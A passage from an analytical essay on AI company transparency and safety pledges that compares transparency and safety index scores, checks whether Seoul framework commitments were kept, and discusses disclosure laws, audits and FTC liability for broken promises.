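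| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what was public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected the rest |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the second edition of the index, used the same 100 indicators as the first. It treats the rise in scores as a sign that the index, along with other pressures, makes companies more transparent. Companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. But much of the improvement came from the researchers' new method of asking companies to write reports. Some of the new information was innocuous, such as that a company had not used human labour to create its training data. Companies seem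 to have been willing to disclose such things once the researchers asked them to and published a ranking.

The gains didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

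Some of this decline may have occurred because the researchers changed many of the index's indicators for 2025. They added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Suppose a company satisfied 60 of the original 100 indicators. The researchers then replace 30 indicators, 20 of which the company had satisfied, with 30 harder ones, and the company satisfies only five of those. Its score falls from 60 to 45 even though it hasn't withdrawn any information. The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages describe different groups of companies.

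However, the new indicators can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two, since both faced the same questions. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024 AI21 Labs said how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't, although it still ranked near the top. So companies probably became less transparent, but by less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests.

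Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers must satisfy auditors, while users of free assistants rarely ask how much energy the training took. This suggests that transparency benefits a company mainly when its customers know what information to ask for.

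A company's ranking also depends heavily on what the researchers ask about. IBM came top here but scored only 53% on the White House commitments, while OpenAI did well on the commitments but poorly here. The two studies share some researchers and much of their method, so a mistake in that method could affect both.

### A safety index from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safely they behave and what they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six subjects, such as risk assessment and governance. They also sent each company a questionnaire.

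Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the subjects they knew well. They judged the companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0, then averaged the grades within each subject and averaged the results across subjects.

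| Company | Overall grade | Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Signed | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Signed | No | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Did not sign | No | No public position |
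| xAI | F (0.65) | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not sign | No | No public position |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Signed | No | Signed |

Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed the same pattern. The leading companies are better at describing their risks than at showing how they would control the worst ones. This could be because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so the low grades don't show that the companies are insincere.

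The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with the statement, whatever precautions it takes. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire.

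Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for misuse by customers, since the institute gives credit for safeguards that a company can enforce only on its own servers. But releasing weights doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, because Meta has released many models' weights and has still published one.

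The reviewers could not verify most of what companies told them. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It does not grade how well companies protect their models' weights, because they disclose so little about it.

In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was already affecting discussions inside the companies and that taking part "shows that they care". But participation isn't clearly growing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the previous edition had replied to the questionnaire. In 2026 five of nine did, and xAI,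 which had replied before, did not. The prospect of low grades doesn't seem to have persuaded every company to cooperate.

### Whether the Seoul signatories published their frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's index covers seven of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, five of the seven had published one, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. The index doesn't cover the other nine signatories, so it can't show how many of the 16 kept the promise.

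Mistral's failure is especially telling because writing a framework costs little compared with training a model, and all its leading rivals had provided examples. Mistral has also signed the EU code, so it is willing to sign safety documents. The institute's reviewers say Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI. A company that doesn't believe in a danger might still sign a pledge about it to look good or to please the governments hosting the summit. Z.ai is harder to judge. The institute points out that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises because they work under a different system, in which even draft rules and non-binding standards influence what they do.

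Publishing a framework is easier than carrying it out. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. Outsiders would need access to the companies to confirm this. The reviewers complained that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on acceptable risk. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

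The companies had also promised at Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous, but the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. The companies produced the documents, then weakened the commitment that could have hurt them most. A company that wanted only publicity would probably do this, but so would a company in an assurance game that expected its rivals to keep going.

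Four of the nine companies in the index have no framework, but the institute says they received some credit in that area for signing relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. Giving credit for signing rewards symbolic adoption, the same weakness that let polluting chemical companies benefit from Responsible Care.

### What changes when disclosure is compulsory

California law now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that companies disclose more under legal requirements than under voluntary commitments.

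xAI is the most suggestive case. It tied for last place in the transparency index of 2025, which mostly concerns information that no law forced it to publish, and it ignored the institute's questionnaire in 2026. Yet it has a published safety framework, which California requires. It had also promised one at Seoul, however, so the law may not be the reason. A better test would compare each company's framework just before and just after the law took effect, and look at whether companies outside the law's reach made similar changes.

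The EU code's effect on public disclosure seems modest so far. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. Signatories may already have been more open before they signed. The code's safety chapter also commits them to describing how a model should behave and providing its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. This information goes in a report to EU officials, so a company can comply without publishing it. Google DeepMind has signed the code and publishes neither item for its main model, while Anthropic publishes both.

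Voluntary testing by outsiders also leaves gaps that a law could close. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which makes the testers less independent. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so the tests could not protect anyone from risks that arose in that period.

Illinois has gone further than California by making independent audits compulsory. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advises legislators on such bills, the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. The White House accord has no rules on either. California has passed two more laws, one to develop standards for auditors and the other requiring anyone who offers AI audits to register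 with the state.

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a client's figures. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron, but the case also shows that an auditor can approve false figures for years before anyone notices. AI auditors also have few agreed measures of whether a model is safe, whereas accountants have settled rules about what counts as revenue.

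### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can have legal force in the United States because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Many states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

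If a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release and then releases one without that test, it has told its customers something false, even though no law required the test. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A company faces less legal risk if it openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, because its customers know the promise no longer holds. Anthropic, for example, announced the end of its pledge to pause.

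Safety pledges are harder to enforce than privacy promises. A court might find a promise to "empower" a safety team too vague to be false. A company could also argue that few subscribers chose its chatbot because of how it guards its model weights. But the FTC can demand internal documents, which Wang and colleagues could not. An investigation could reveal private conduct that a study of public documents misses, and partly make up for the White House never appointing a monitor.

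Attorneys general have begun to use consumer law against AI companies, although not mainly over pledges. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the eight states suing OpenAI over harm to minors followed the model of New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. Florida's complaint that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety is closer to a case about a broken pledge.

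The risk of a lawsuit could lead some companies to make vaguer promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precise promise earns a company goodwill worth 10 and a vague one earns 6. Breaking the precise promise would cost the company 30 in court, while nobody could prove a breach of the vague one. A company with a 20% chance of breaking the precise promise expects to lose 6 in court. That reduces the promise's value to 4, so the company makes the vague one. A more reliable company with a 5% chance of breaking it expects to lose only 1.5, so it still prefers the precise promise, which is worth 8.5.

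In this example liability helps because it lets customers take a precise promise as a sign that a company is reliable. But that works only if the authorities usually catch companies that break their promises. If they catch one breach in five, the unreliable company's expected loss falls to 1.2, so it makes the precise promise too, and customers can no longer tell the two companies apart.

Some companies seem to be promising less. Anthropic now calls many of its safety goals targets rather than commitments. It gave reasons other than fear of lawsuits for this change, and there is no direct evidence that such fear drove it. Few companies set numerical limits on the danger they would accept. Such limits would make a breach easier to prove, but they are also technically hard to set.

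Legislators can require companies to make commitments, so that companies can't avoid liability by staying silent. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But each company still writes its own framework, and stricter enforcement gives it more reason to make commitments that are easy to keep.
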